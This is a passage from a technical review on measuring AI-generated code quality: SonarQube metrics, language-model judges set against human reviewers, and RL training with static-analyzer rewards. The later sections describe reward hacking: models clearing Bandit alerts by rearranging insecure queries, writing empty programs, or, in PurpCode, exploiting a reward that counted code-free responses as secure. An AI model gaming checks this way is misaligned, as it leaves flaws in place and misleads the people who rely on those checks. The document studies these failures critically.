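| Rated ease of understanding | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |

Code with higher cognitive complexity took longer to understand, and people rated it as somewhat harder. They made only slightly more mistakes on it, perhaps because they read it more slowly. In the one experiment with brain scans, which used 12 pieces of code, the average correlation between cognitive complexity and brain activity was zero.

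A correlation of 0.54 is high for this field. An earlier study by Scalabrino and colleagues tested 121 metrics, and only one correlated with time, weakly, at 0.11. But that study was a single experiment, and the results for cognitive complexity also varied widely between experiments. The 0.54 correlation is between a score and participants' average time, so it would be lower for predicting how long one developer takes. It also doesn't control for code length, and longer code takes longer to read whatever its structure.

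SonarSource's original evidence for the metric was weaker. The company checked whether the teams behind 22 open-source projects fixed the code the metric flagged, and reported an acceptance rate of 77%. Developers may fix flagged code because they agree it is confusing, or because they want the warning to go away.

### Time to repair the issues

SonarQube estimates repair times in minutes, so researchers can compare its estimates with measured times. For *How long do Junior Developers take to Remove Technical Debt Items?* (Lenarduzzi, Mandić and colleagues, 2020), 185 students in Finland and Serbia built software in teams, repaired the issues SonarQube found, and recorded how long each repair took. According to the summary, they never needed more than half the estimated time and sometimes needed a twentieth of it. In the detailed results, however, the Finnish teams took longer than estimated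 on 19 of the 104 kinds of issue.

Two related studies also found that SonarQube's estimates of remediation time were mostly too high. *On the Accuracy of SonarQube Technical Debt Remediation Time* (Baldassarre and Romano, 2019) reports on 65 novices working on 15 projects, where the estimates were most accurate for code smells and least accurate for bugs. *On the diffuseness of technical debt items and accuracy of remediation time* (Romano, 2020) reports a similar overestimate for 81 junior developers on 21 projects. Experienced developers might work faster, or they might spend longer looking for a better solution.

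The size of the error varies between estimates, so a program with a few issues whose repair times are overestimated can look worse than one that would take longer to repair. If every estimate were twice the true value, rankings based on the total would stay the same.

Even perfect estimates of repair time would not measure maintainability, because they leave out the extra time that an unrepaired problem adds to each later change. In the debt metaphor, repair time is the principal and this extra time is the interest. Renaming a badly named variable takes a minute, but the bad name might delay every future reader by five. An unused import also takes a minute to remove, but it may never slow anyone down.

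### SonarQube as a measuring instrument

Researchers nevertheless use SonarQube to decide whether people or models write more maintainable code. Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues (2025), in *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?*, compared human and GPT-4o solutions to Python exercises. The exercises came from a collection of 10,000 and were at introductory, interview and competition level. GPT-4o answered in three ways: from the question alone, with sample solutions in the prompt, and after extra training on 240 questions and answers.

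The paper concludes that the model's code has fewer bugs and generally needs less repair effort. Human code accounted for 89% of the bugs that SonarQube found at the introductory level, 83% at the interview level and 95% at the competition level. In introductory exercises, an issue took an estimated average of 7.2 minutes to repair in human code and 3.75 minutes in code that GPT-4o wrote from the question alone.

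These percentages add up to 100 across the four sources of code, so they are shares of all the bugs found, not bugs per program. The collection contains several human solutions for many questions, which could raise the human share. The specially trained model had the smallest share of code smells at every level and looked cleanest overall, but its test set had only 480 questions, which could account for some of that. The average repair time depends on the mix of issues, not their number, so code with ten four-minute issues has a better average than code with a single seven-minute issue.

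The maintainability result is also less favourable to the model than the headline suggests. At the introductory level, the answers GPT-4o wrote from the question alone contained 51% of the code smells, compared with 22% for human code. Human code had the largest share only at the competition level.

The researchers ran 15 solutions from each source. All 15 human solutions passed, as did 13 that GPT-4o wrote after seeing sample solutions, 8 that it wrote from the question alone, and 7 from the specially trained version. The specially trained version had the cleanest code and the fewest passes, though with 15 programs each, the difference between 7 and 8 is meaningless. Still, about half the code that SonarQube graded favourably may not have solved its task.

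The human code came from websites such as Codeforces, where people compete to solve puzzles and don't have to maintain their solutions. The researchers acknowledge that these programmers may have given quality little priority. One issue that SonarQube rated critical was an `import *` line in a nine-line script that didn't use the imported module. The study shows that GPT-4o follows SonarQube's rules more closely than contest programmers do in some respects, but not how either's code would compare with professional code that a team expects to maintain.

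Szych and Schwerk (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, had GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4 each make three attempts at a program that builds an evolutionary tree from DNA sequences. SonarQube gave all nine programs an A for maintainability, with debt ratios of at most 1.1%, so the grade didn't distinguish them. The researchers then showed ten developers one program per model and asked which they would choose to work with.

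| Program | Code smells | Estimated repair time | Debt ratio | Tests passed (of 7) | Developers who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 41 minutes | 0.2% | 2 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6 | 27 minutes | 0.3% | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 64 minutes | 0.7% | 4 | 0 |

The most popular program had the most code smells, but its lead of six votes to four is too small to establish that developers prefer it. The table does show that the ranking of programs can depend on which SonarQube metric a researcher picks. Claude's program has more code smells and a longer repair time than DeepSeek's, but a better debt ratio. The published figures imply that its ratio is better because the program is considerably longer.

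The developers' judgment of the GPT-4.1 program matched SonarQube's repair time, but their reasons were mostly outside SonarQube's rules. They complained about unhelpful comments, a chaotic structure, and hard-coded values that a user should have been able to configure.

Other analyzers raise the same validity problem. *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (Blyth, Licorish and colleagues, 2025) measures maintainability by counting the messages that Pylint, a Python checker, labels "refactor". Yao and colleagues use MyPy as a training reward, which likewise assumes that code with fewer type errors will be easier to change.

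### Time to change the code later

The most direct evidence comes from developers who change the code. *Ghost Echoes Revealed* cites an earlier study of commercial software by CodeScene's researchers, in which changes to files rated "alert" took 124% longer than changes to healthy files. The alert files also had 15 times as many defects and took a much less predictable time to change. In a later study, alert-level code took longer to change when the developers had written little of it.

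These differences are large and concern the outcome that matters, but they don't prove that poor structure caused the delays. The files on alert may be longer, and they may handle the most difficult parts of the business, where any change would be slow. The comparison is also between files that score below 4 and files that score 9 or above, so it provides little guidance on whether a program that scores 9.8 is easier to change than one that scores 9.4, a difference that could decide a comparison between two coding models.

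The evidence for SonarQube's rules is weaker. Research cited in *Ghost Echoes Revealed* found no correlation between the number of rule violations in a file and the time developers took to resolve issues. In *Some SonarQube Issues have a Significant but Small Effect on Faults*, Lenarduzzi, Saarimäki and Taibi (2019) examined 33 Java projects from the Apache Software Foundation and found that some kinds of issue were associated with more faults or more frequent changes, but the effects were small.

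The debt ratio's weakness can also affect this research. *Towards Measuring the Impact of Technical Debt on Lead Time* (2024) uses two years of company data to relate technical debt to how long work takes, and divides each component's debt by the component's size. If such a study finds no relationship, debt may not affect how long work takes, or dividing by size may have hidden the effect.

An experiment could separate the effect of structure from the difficulty of the work. Researchers would give developers who had never seen the program one of two versions that behave identically but have different maintainability scores, then time everyone on the same change. With `find_users`, one group could start from a single shared function and the other from four copies, and both would add search by email address. The researchers would also need to check that the second group had updated all four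 copies, since a developer who forgets one finishes sooner.

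## Language-model judges compared with human reviewers

A language-model judge can consider things that a maintainability formula leaves out, such as whether a variable's name is misleading. Researchers test these judges by comparing their verdicts with people's, and have reported agreement ranging from barely above chance to over 90%. But their studies addressed different questions, and the highest figure is one of the least informative.

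### Choosing the code a developer preferred

In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges on choices developers had made between two models' answers to the same request. The requests were to complete code at the cursor, edit a highlighted passage, or solve a programming problem in a chat, with about 500 choices of each kind. The judges included GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and four models trained specifically for judging.

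The best judges matched the developers 6 to 18 percentage points more often than chance, counting only pairs on which a judge made the same choice after the researchers swapped the order of the answers. Judges often changed their choice after the swap. The third and fourth columns below are calculated from the paper's two accuracy figures, assuming its overall accuracy counts every changed choice as an error.

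| Work | Best judge on consistent pairs | Consistent pairs | Match if changed choices count as coin flips | Match by other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Claude Sonnet 4, 68% | 82% | 65% | 83% |
| Editing | Skywork Critic, 56% | 57% | 53% | 67% |
| Chat | Atla Selene 1, 67% | 36% | 56% | 70% |

Atla Selene 1 looks good on chat only because its figure leaves out nearly two-thirds of the pairs. GPT-5 mini would be the better choice. It was consistent on 88% of pairs and matched developers on 66% of those.

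The last column is the share of developers' choices that a majority of other annotators matched. These annotators also differed from the developers on some pairs, so some of the judges' shortfall reflects differences in taste. The column is based on only 30 pairs for each kind of work, so its margin of error is 13 to 17 points either way.

To see which criteria judges weigh differently from developers, Mittal and colleagues listed criteria and had GPT-5.1 mark which answer in each pair better met each one. They then fitted one statistical model to the developers' choices and one to each judge's, and compared the weights. The weights differed significantly for eight criteria.

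In code completion, judges gave too much weight to whether the code works and fits the surrounding logic, and too little to whether it is explicit and clear. In edits, they also undervalued clarity. In chat, they overvalued explanations of the code and undervalued detail specific to the developer's problem.

One completion had to count, for each day, how many consecutive earlier days had a stock price no higher than that day's. The developer chose a version that handles the first day before the loop. Five of the eight judges that chose consistently preferred a version whose loop handles every day.

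These weights describe patterns in the choices, not stated reasons, and they depend on how GPT-5.1 assessed clarity. Still, a judge that undervalues clarity is a poor substitute for a developer when the goal is code that others can easily change.

### Refactorings with only one right answer

Amorim, Fortunato and colleagues (2026), in *High Agreement, Shallow Reasoning*, report much higher agreement. They gave two models 146 pairs of Java methods from before and after a refactoring, a change to the code's structure that is meant to preserve its behaviour. In 84 pairs, a programmer had moved part of a method into a new one, and in the other 62, a programmer had renamed a variable. The researchers counted a preference for the refactored version as agreement with human reviewers. ChatGPT 5-mini preferred that version in 91.8% of pairs and Llama 4 Scout in 82.9%.

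But the refactored version is the right answer in all 146 pairs, so a judge that always chose it would score 100%. The prompt also labelled the original "code 1" and the refactored version "code 2" every time, so a judge that simply favoured the second option would score well too. Since no refactoring in the sample counts as harmful, the study can't show whether either model would recognize a harmful one.

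The human verdicts are also uncertain. The researchers kept pairs on which two reviewers had agreed that the refactoring was correct, but a reviewer can consider a refactoring correct without preferring the result. The paper describes a case in which reviewers rejected the refactored version for adding redundancy, although the paper's scoring treats that version as better.

The paper reports a kappa of 0.73 between the two models, which would be substantial agreement, but its own counts give a kappa of about 0.09. The models gave the same answer on 115 of the 146 pairs (78.8%), but both chose the refactored version so often that chance alone would produce 76.6% agreement. They therefore hardly agree about which refactorings are doubtful.

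In 33 pairs, at least one model did not choose the refactored version. The researchers attributed 13 of these to missing context, 10 to misunderstandings such as mistaking relocated code for deleted code, 8 to a preference for neat style and names, and 2 to prompt or parsing errors. Most of the 33 involved a newly extracted method, which is hard to assess without seeing the rest of the class.

### Rating readability

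*Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced CoReEval, a benchmark of 656 pieces of code that people had rated for readability. Ten models scored the same code under many combinations of prompts and settings. With general prompts, the correlation between the models' scores and people's was 0.25 for Java, 0.02 for Python, and zero for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming graphics chips. An older statistical model that uses measurable features of the code had a correlation of 0.31 with people's scores for Java.

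The judges were also more lenient than people. They rated 65% of the code readable, compared with 44% for people, and on CUDA the figures were 49% and 16%. The judges also had trouble putting the code in the right order. Leniency alone wouldn't cause this or lower a correlation, because adding a point to every score leaves the order unchanged.

These results are a weak guide to current judges. Six of the ten models had only about 4 to 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. The Python result may partly reflect a lack of variety, since people rated only 2% of the Python code unreadable. That doesn't explain the CUDA result, since they rated 31% of the CUDA code unreadable.

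### Checking explicit requirements

Language-model judges do better when the criteria are written down. In *ProjDevBench*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build complete programs, mostly in C++. A language-model judge then decided whether each submission broke an explicit requirement, such as a ban on certain library headers or on changes to a protected file. The judge agreed with the majority of human annotators 85.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71.

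Those two figures imply a chance agreement of about 49%, which means that neither the judge nor the people can have given the same answer more than about 60% of the time. A dominant answer therefore didn't inflate the agreement here, although it did with the refactorings. The paper's section on this comparison doesn't give the number of submissions or name the judge model, which makes it hard to know how precise the figures are or which judges they apply to.

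In Shi and colleagues' study at Google, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the harder task of deciding whether 115 patches were valid, using rubrics that it had drafted and people had edited. The raters' consensus was that only 44 were valid. The researchers also tried giving the judge other information. The counts below are calculated from their published rates.

| What the judge received | Valid patches rejected (of 44) | Invalid patches accepted (of 71) | Separation | Kappa |
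|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited rubric | 3 | 22 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Unedited rubric | 15 | 19 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Unedited rubric, written without a template | 8 | 35 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| The accepted fix, without a rubric | 7 | 29 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

Editing the rubrics cut false alarms from 15 to 3, but misses rose slightly, from 19 to 22. This fits the edits people made. They changed 44 of the 50 drafts, and in 31 they removed unnecessary requirements, such as minimal changes or additional tests, leaving fewer requirements on which the judge could reject a patch.

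The judge was more accurate on patches that all three raters had initially labelled the same way. On those 81 patches, it rejected 2 of 35 valid patches and accepted 8 of 46 invalid ones, a separation of 0.77. On the 34 patches that the raters had to discuss, it rejected 1 of 9 valid patches and accepted 14 of 25 invalid ones, a separation of 0.33. The consensus labels for those 34 are also the least certain, so some of the judge's apparent errors may be defensible.

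Individual raters had an average kappa of 0.76 with the consensus, compared with the judge's 0.57. The comparison favours the raters because their own labels helped form the consensus.

Because the judge misses some invalid patches, its rejection rate understates their share. In the wider experiment, it rejected 219 of the 504 patches that had passed the tests, or 43%. Correcting for the judge's error rates raises the estimated invalid share to about 59%, close to the 62% in the labelled sample.

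The Qwen team's *The Verification Horizon* describes a judge that checks programming tasks before they enter training. The judge can open files and run commands in the project. Measured against human labels, the judge had an F1 score of 0.91 to 0.95 on whether a task's instructions were clear, but only 0.75 to 0.81 on whether the tests matched the instructions. The second question requires working out what the tests cover. Showing the judge the accepted fix raised its recall on that question from 79% to 87% and lowered its precision from 79% to 76%.

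### The same accuracy with opposite errors

In *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?*, Shen (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge resolutions of merge conflicts, which occur when two programmers change the same lines in separate copies of a program. The judge compared each proposed resolution with the developer's own and decided whether it was an acceptable match. Shen first tested the judge on 292 resolutions by conventional merge tools, which people had already labelled.

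The judge accepted 117 of the 181 acceptable resolutions and none of the 111 unacceptable ones. Shen reports this as a precision of 100% and a recall of 64.6%, with acceptance as the positive result. If rejection is the positive result instead, the judge missed no unacceptable resolutions and had a false-alarm rate of 35% on the acceptable ones.

Shen's judge was 78% accurate, the same as Google's judge with edited rubrics, but it accepted too few resolutions, while Google's accepted too many patches. Google's judge accepted 55% of the patches when 38% were valid, and Shen's accepted 40% of the resolutions when 62% were acceptable. If used to filter training data, Google's judge would keep nearly all the good code, but about a third of the patches it kept would be invalid. Shen's would produce a clean set but discard a third of the good code.

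Finding no misses in 111 cases is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3%, and the rate may change when the judge grades something else. Shen later graded resolutions by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Five failed a simple structural check because they didn't parse as Java or declared something twice, and the judge accepted four of them. An ordinary program can detect such errors with little computation, so Shen recommends not leaving them to a language model.

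On genuinely incompatible changes, the judge accepted 55% of GPT-5.4's resolutions. Shen calls this a conservative lower bound, which is reasonable if the judge rarely accepts bad resolutions. If it also wrongly rejected 35% of the acceptable resolutions in this set, the true figure would be about 85%. But some of the tools' resolutions in the first test covered a different amount of code from the developer's version, which could have caused extra rejections. The judge may therefore wrongly reject a smaller share of the models' acceptable resolutions, and the true figure could be well below 85%.

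### Agreeing with security engineers

The judge that Lunghi and colleagues used for RiskyPy agreed with each of two engineers slightly more often than the engineers agreed with each other. This doesn't establish that the judge is better than the engineers.

When the two engineers agreed on a program, the judge gave the same verdict 85% of the time, with a margin of about 12 points either way because there were so few programs. This figure can be worked out from the published percentages. Of the 50 programs, the judge agreed with one engineer on 37 (74%) and with the other on 36 (72%), and the engineers agreed with each other on 33 (66%), which makes 106 agreements in total. A program on which all three gave the same verdict counts as three agreements, and any other program counts as one, so all three must have agreed on 28 of the 33 programs on which the engineers agreed.

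One engineer called 30 programs secure, and the other called 17 secure. Since they disagreed on only 17 programs, the more lenient engineer must have passed 15 of those, so the two differed mainly in strictness. The judge agreed with one engineer on nine of the disputed programs and with the other on eight, so its verdicts were not clearly closer to either engineer's.

These figures don't show whether the judge finds vulnerabilities that both engineers overlooked, or how often it makes the same mistakes they do. Running the judge on the BaxBench applications, which the benchmark attacks directly, would better test whether its verdicts predict successful attacks.

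RiskyPy also relies on a language-model judge to decide which programs work. If that judge wrongly passes a broken program, the program enters the security counts.

### Rejecting correct code

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, examined false alarms in a simpler setting. They took more than 700 short programming tasks from three benchmarks, each with a correct and a buggy solution, and asked five models whether the code met the written requirement. The models couldn't run the code. One prompt asked only for a verdict, another also asked for an explanation, and the fullest asked for a repair as well. Jin and Chen compared the verdicts with the benchmarks' labels rather than with human opinion.

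The table compares the shortest prompt with the fullest. HumanEval and MBPP are two of the benchmarks. The separation figures follow from the published error rates.

| Judge and benchmark | Correct code rejected, verdict only | Correct code rejected, full prompt | Separation, verdict only | Separation, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 26% | 73% | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o, MBPP | 36% | 88% | 0.60 | 0.12 |
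| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval | 26% | 36% | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, MBPP | 59% | 62% | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, HumanEval | 26% | 34% | 0.66 | 0.60 |

Asking GPT-4o for more made it much stricter. It rejected the few buggy HumanEval programs it had previously accepted, but it also rejected nearly three times as many correct ones as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed less.

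Half the programs in this experiment were buggy, and false alarms would be a bigger problem with a better coding model. If 90% of that model's programs were correct and GPT-4o kept its HumanEval error rates, GPT-4o with the full prompt would reject 76% of all the programs, and only 13% of the rejected programs would contain a bug. With the short prompt, it would reject 33% of all the programs, and 29% of those rejected would contain a bug.

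Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that the judge gave for wrongly rejecting code. In 48%, the judge claimed that the logic was wrong, often without a testable counterexample, and in 14% it added a requirement that the task didn't contain. Most of the rest claimed a mistake at a boundary value or misread the requirement. Complaints about style were rare. Jin and Chen acknowledge that some rejections may be defensible, since a short task description can have more than one plausible meaning and the benchmark's solution follows only one.

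When GPT-4o correctly rejected a buggy program, it almost always described the symptom, such as a wrong output, but identified the type of bug only 58% to 71% of the time. That doesn't affect a reward based on the verdict alone, but it could mislead a developer or a model that uses the explanation to repair the code.

The researchers reduced the false alarms by running the judge's proposed repair. If the original program and the repaired one both passed the tests and produced the same outputs, the system overturned the rejection. Across the five judges, the average share of correct programs rejected fell from 55% to 16% on HumanEval and from 69% to 29% on MBPP, with a small increase in misses. This method needs tests that can show whether the judge's complaint is correct, so it can't check a complaint about readability.

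Asking a judge for an explanation doesn't always make it this strict. Google's judge also had to give one, yet with an edited rubric it rejected only 3 of 44 valid patches. It ran on a different model and wrote its reasoning before the verdict, whereas Jin and Chen's prompts asked for the verdict first. The rubric also defined what a valid fix required, which left less room to invent requirements. Neither study tested which of these differences mattered.

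### What newer judges could change

These judges are all older than the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so their error rates may be out of date. Mittal and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5 gives some idea of what might improve. By the calculation used for the first table, GPT-5 kept the same choice after a swap on 86% of completions, compared with 72% for GPT-4o, and it was also more consistent on edits and chat. This greater consistency didn't reliably bring it closer to developers' preferences. On consistent pairs, GPT-5 matched developers more often than GPT-4o in completion, 63% against 54%, but slightly less often on edits and chat.

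The 25 errors by Google's judge also suggest a limit to how much a more capable model would help. In 10 of them, the judge overlooked a written requirement, which a more capable model might notice. Another 9 were about whether to accept unnecessary changes, and 6 came from ambiguity in the rubric. A better model could guess what the team would want in those cases, but having the team decide and write down its decision would be more reliable.

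### Ranking models and choosing between programs

A judge that is poor at choosing between two programs can still rank models correctly, given enough tasks. Suppose people prefer model A's program to model B's on 60% of tasks, and a judge matches their choice on 60% of tasks, with random errors. The judge will prefer A's program on 52% of tasks (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). With 100 tasks, it would put A ahead only about two times in three. With 10,000 tasks, it would almost always put A ahead, though 40% of its individual choices would still be wrong.

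The Qwen team's judges of web pages reportedly agreed with people more closely on how to rank models than on which of two pages was better. Their rankings of eight models had a Spearman correlation of 0.81 to 0.91 with people's rankings, where 1 means the same order. On individual pairs of pages, they agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. That would be worse than guessing (50%) if every pair had a winner, but slightly better than guessing (about 33%) if both sides could also call a tie and gave the three answers about equally often.

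Averaging over more tasks makes a leaderboard's ranking more accurate if the judge's errors are random, but it doesn't remove a consistent bias towards something that one model does more than another. If a judge scores long explanations more favourably than developers do, a model that writes them will keep its advantage however many tasks the benchmark contains.

Training depends on the judge's individual choices. GRPO compares several attempts by the same model at the same task, and these may differ less than programs by a strong and a weak model. Random errors in these comparisons mostly slow learning, but errors that favour a particular habit can teach the model that habit. A judge's agreement with the rankings on a human leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that it would make a good reward. A more relevant test would have people and the judge compare attempts by one model at one task.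 Google's study comes closest, because a single repair system wrote up to three patches for each bug, but its published error rates pool the patches for all 48 bugs.

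## Experiments that train or steer models with analyzer alerts

Suppose `find_users` builds its SQL query by joining strings inside the call to `execute`, and Bandit flags it with medium confidence. A model can clear the alert in three ways. It can fix the flaw by passing the username as a parameter. It can return an empty list without querying the database, which breaks the function. Or it can build the query on one line and run it on the next, which lowers Bandit's confidence and clears the alert but leaves the flaw in place. Functional tests catch the empty list, but distinguishing the real fix from the rearranged query takes a security test, an exploit or a careful reader.

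### Training on alerts and tests together

Yao and colleagues presented their training method, REAL, at NeurIPS 2025. They wrote their own taint analyzer because they found CodeQL unexpectedly ineffective on their security tasks. Their analyzer rewrites each program so that each variable is assigned only once, which makes user input easier to trace. It identifies sanitizers using rough rules that lean towards raising an alert. The analyzer covers 18 CWEs, but the paper explains only the injection case in detail. Another of the 18 is missing authorization, which doesn't obviously fit the pattern of input reaching a dangerous call.

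The researchers used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to train Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Like GRPO, PPO makes well-rewarded programs more likely, but it compares each reward with a second model's prediction instead of a group average. A small penalty discouraged each model from drifting far from its starting point.

The table shows how the 7-billion-parameter model performed on test tasks it had not trained on. SecCodePLT+ has 164 tasks covering various weaknesses, SafeSQL has 85 database tasks, and APPS+ has 519 programming puzzles, whose solutions MyPy checks for maintainability. Supervised fine-tuning means training the model to imitate correct solutions.

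| Benchmark and training | Passes all tests | Clean | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecCodePLT+, untrained | 30% | 39% | 11% |
| SecCodePLT+, supervised fine-tuning | 87% | 51% | 46% |
| SecCodePLT+, REAL | 76% | 83% | 62% |
| SafeSQL, untrained | 65% | 88% | 59% |
| SafeSQL, supervised fine-tuning | 81% | 89% | 73% |
| SafeSQL, REAL | 86% | 100% | 86% |
| APPS+, untrained | 59% | 16% | 11% |
| APPS+, supervised fine-tuning | 53% | 87% | 47% |
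| APPS+, REAL | 67% | 92% | 62% |

On SecCodePLT+, fine-tuning produced more working programs than REAL did, so REAL's lead comes entirely from clean code. With the smallest model, fine-tuning also led on the combined measure, by 46% to 40%. Oddly, a model trained to imitate safe solutions wrote clean code only half the time. It may have copied the solutions imperfectly, or the analyzer may flag some of them.

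Yao and colleagues also trained the models on each half of the reward separately. On SecCodePLT+, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 29% on the combined measure with either half alone. On SafeSQL, training on tests alone cut the share of clean programs from 88% to 6%. That reward didn't use the analyzer, so this result isn't circular. It suggests that training for working code can make a model less secure unless the reward also discourages insecure code.

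Rewarding only clean code had produced empty programs in the early attempt. In these runs it did less damage, mostly to the smallest model. After that model was trained with MyPy's result as the only reward, 99.8% of its APPS+ programs were clean, but the share that passed their tests fell from 20% to 4%. The largest model's pass rate fell only from 59% to 56%, presumably because it could add type annotations without disturbing the rest of the program.

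### Averaging the two scores or requiring both

The REAL paper doesn't give a value for α, the weight its reward puts on quality rather than tests, but it describes the two scores as averaged, which implies 0.5. Multiplying the scores instead would give a program no reward unless it is clean and passes at least some tests.

| Program | Average (α = 0.5) | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, passes every test | 1 | 1 |
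| Clean, passes half the tests | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Clean, runs but fails every test | 0.5 | 0 |
| Flagged, passes every test | 0.5 | 0 |
| Flagged, runs but fails every test | 0 | 0 |

The average gives a harmless program that does nothing useful the same reward as a working program that an attacker could break into. A program that runs, does nothing and triggers no alert gets 0.5, which is more than an untrained model's programs would typically get early in training. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model passed all tests on 30% of the SecCodePLT+ tasks and wrote clean code on 39%, so its programs would average roughly 0.34, ignoring credit for partly passed tests and the penalty of −1 for programs that don't run.

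Under the product, the useless program would earn 0 and the model's own attempts about 0.11. But nearly nine in ten programs would earn 0, which leaves the model little to learn from. With the average, a model can learn to write clean code before it can solve the task. In an example from SafeSQL, the smallest model first switched to parameterized queries while still combining two conditions with "and" where the task required "or", then corrected the logic later in training.

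Sacrificing functionality for a clean report can raise the reward, depending on α. Suppose a flagged program passes every test, and clearing the alert makes it fail a share c of them. The reward changes by α − (1 − α)c, so it rises whenever c is less than α / (1 − α). At α = 0.5, clearing the alert raises the reward unless the program then fails every test. At α = 0.2, it does so only if the program fails fewer than a quarter of the tests.

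The product doesn't solve this problem, because a flagged program gets zero reward and clearing the alert raises the reward as long as one test still passes. If the alert was a false alarm, training rewards the model for damaging a sound program with no benefit. REAL's analyzer errs towards false alarms, which makes this more likely.

### One analyzer for training and scoring

The "clean" column in REAL's results comes from the same analyzer that supplied the reward, so both miss any flaw the analyzer has no rule for. The rise from 39% to 83% on SecCodePLT+ therefore shows that the model learned to pass the analyzer's checks, including on new tasks, but not how many of the programs would survive an attack.

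One comparison in the paper appears to address this. Yao and colleagues trained another set of models using the security tests that come with SecCodePLT+ and SafeSQL in place of the analyzer. On SecCodePLT+, 32% of the largest model's programs worked and raised no alerts from REAL's analyzer, compared with 62% for REAL. This measure favours REAL, which was trained on that analyzer. Scoring both models with the security tests as well would have been more informative. REAL's advantage in working programs, 76% to 63%, doesn't depend on the analyzer.

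Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested REAL's reward more independently in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*. They trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder models on different security rewards and scored them with functional and security tests that were not used in training. One of the rewards came from their own system, FALCON, which has a language model write attack scripts and then runs them against the program. In training, FALCON gives its security reward unless the program crashes or a fixed rule finds evidence of a successful attack in the record of the run.

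Every model improved on the reward it was trained on. At both model sizes, FALCON's reward produced better scores on the held-out tests than REAL's. Combining the two rewards produced better scores than either alone, so the analyzer's alerts contributed something that the attacks didn't. The researchers have an interest in FALCON's success, but neither reward had used the held-out tests.

### Clean programs that don't work

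*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) tried a similar reward on a much smaller scale. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with PPO on competitive programming problems, weighting functional correctness at 0.6 and a security score from Bandit at 0.4. A binary reward for correctness would almost always be zero for such a weak model, so they gave partial credit: 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without an error, 0.6 for printing anything, and the rest according to the share of tests passed.

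Partial credit further favors security over function. A clean program that prints a wrong answer scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4, or 0.76. A program that passes every test but has the lowest security score gets 0.6.

The pilot couldn't show whether this matters, because Bandit raised no alert on any program in the evaluation, so the security term added the same 0.4 to every reward. Of the 20 problems given to each model, the best version wrote valid Python for 60%, up from 45% after supervised fine-tuning, and passed at least one test on a single problem. Sijwali and Saha present the pilot as a check that the training system works, and they acknowledge that the security part remains untested.

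The perfect Bandit score is weaker evidence of clean code than it seems, because an analyzer reports nothing about a program it can't parse. One version wrote valid Python for only 15% of the problems and still counted as 100% clean. Similarly, in the larger comparison of untrained models that preceded the pilot, StarCoder2 had the highest share of clean programs (99.7%) but the lowest shares with valid syntax (20.2%) and with all tests passed (1.3%). *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) avoids this error by computing its reward from the analyzer Pylint only when a program parses.

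Refusing to write code is another way to avoid alerts. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) used Amazon's CodeGuru analyzer to reward a model for writing secure Python. Responses without code always counted as secure, and the model learned to exploit this. The researchers then gave the full reward of 1 only to responses that contained code and triggered no alerts. Refusals received 0.8, because the model also had to learn to turn down requests for malware.

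With that reward, refusing a coding task has a higher expected reward than attempting it whenever the model's chance of writing clean code is below 80%. The trained model didn't resort to refusing, probably because the training mix also included ordinary programming problems with tests and harmless security questions that it was supposed to answer. It answered 98% of harmless requests that sounded like cyberattacks, up from 90% before training.

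PurpCode first trains the model to imitate worked examples that apply written security rules, then trains it with GRPO on the rewards. The table compares these two stages with two earlier methods, SafeCoder and ProSec, all applied to the same 14-billion-parameter model. CodeLMSec counts a program as secure if CodeQL finds nothing. CWEval counts only programs that both work and are secure. It checks this by running tests, which Liu and colleagues say are supplemented with CodeQL. HumanEval+ tests ordinary programming.

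| Training | CodeLMSec, clean | CWEval, working and secure | HumanEval+, working |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6% | 48% | 79.9% |
| SafeCoder | 97.9% | 20% | 48.8% |
| ProSec | 52.1% | 56% | 82.3% |
| PurpCode, examples only | 54.7% | 52% | 81.1% |
| PurpCode, examples and rewards | 98.4% | 52% | 82.4% |

SafeCoder's model looks almost perfectly secure when judged by alerts alone, but much of that result came from lost functionality. The number of its programs that both worked and were secure fell by more than half, and the model refused most harmless requests that sounded like attacks.

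PurpCode kept the model's programming ability. Its reward stage raised the clean share on CodeLMSec by 44 percentage points but did not change the CWEval score. The CWEval percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests 25 tasks, so a real but moderate improvement could have gone undetected. CodeLMSec may also contain more of the weaknesses that analyzers detect. Still, the two benchmarks support very different conclusions about how much safer the model became.

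### A trained detector instead of an analyzer

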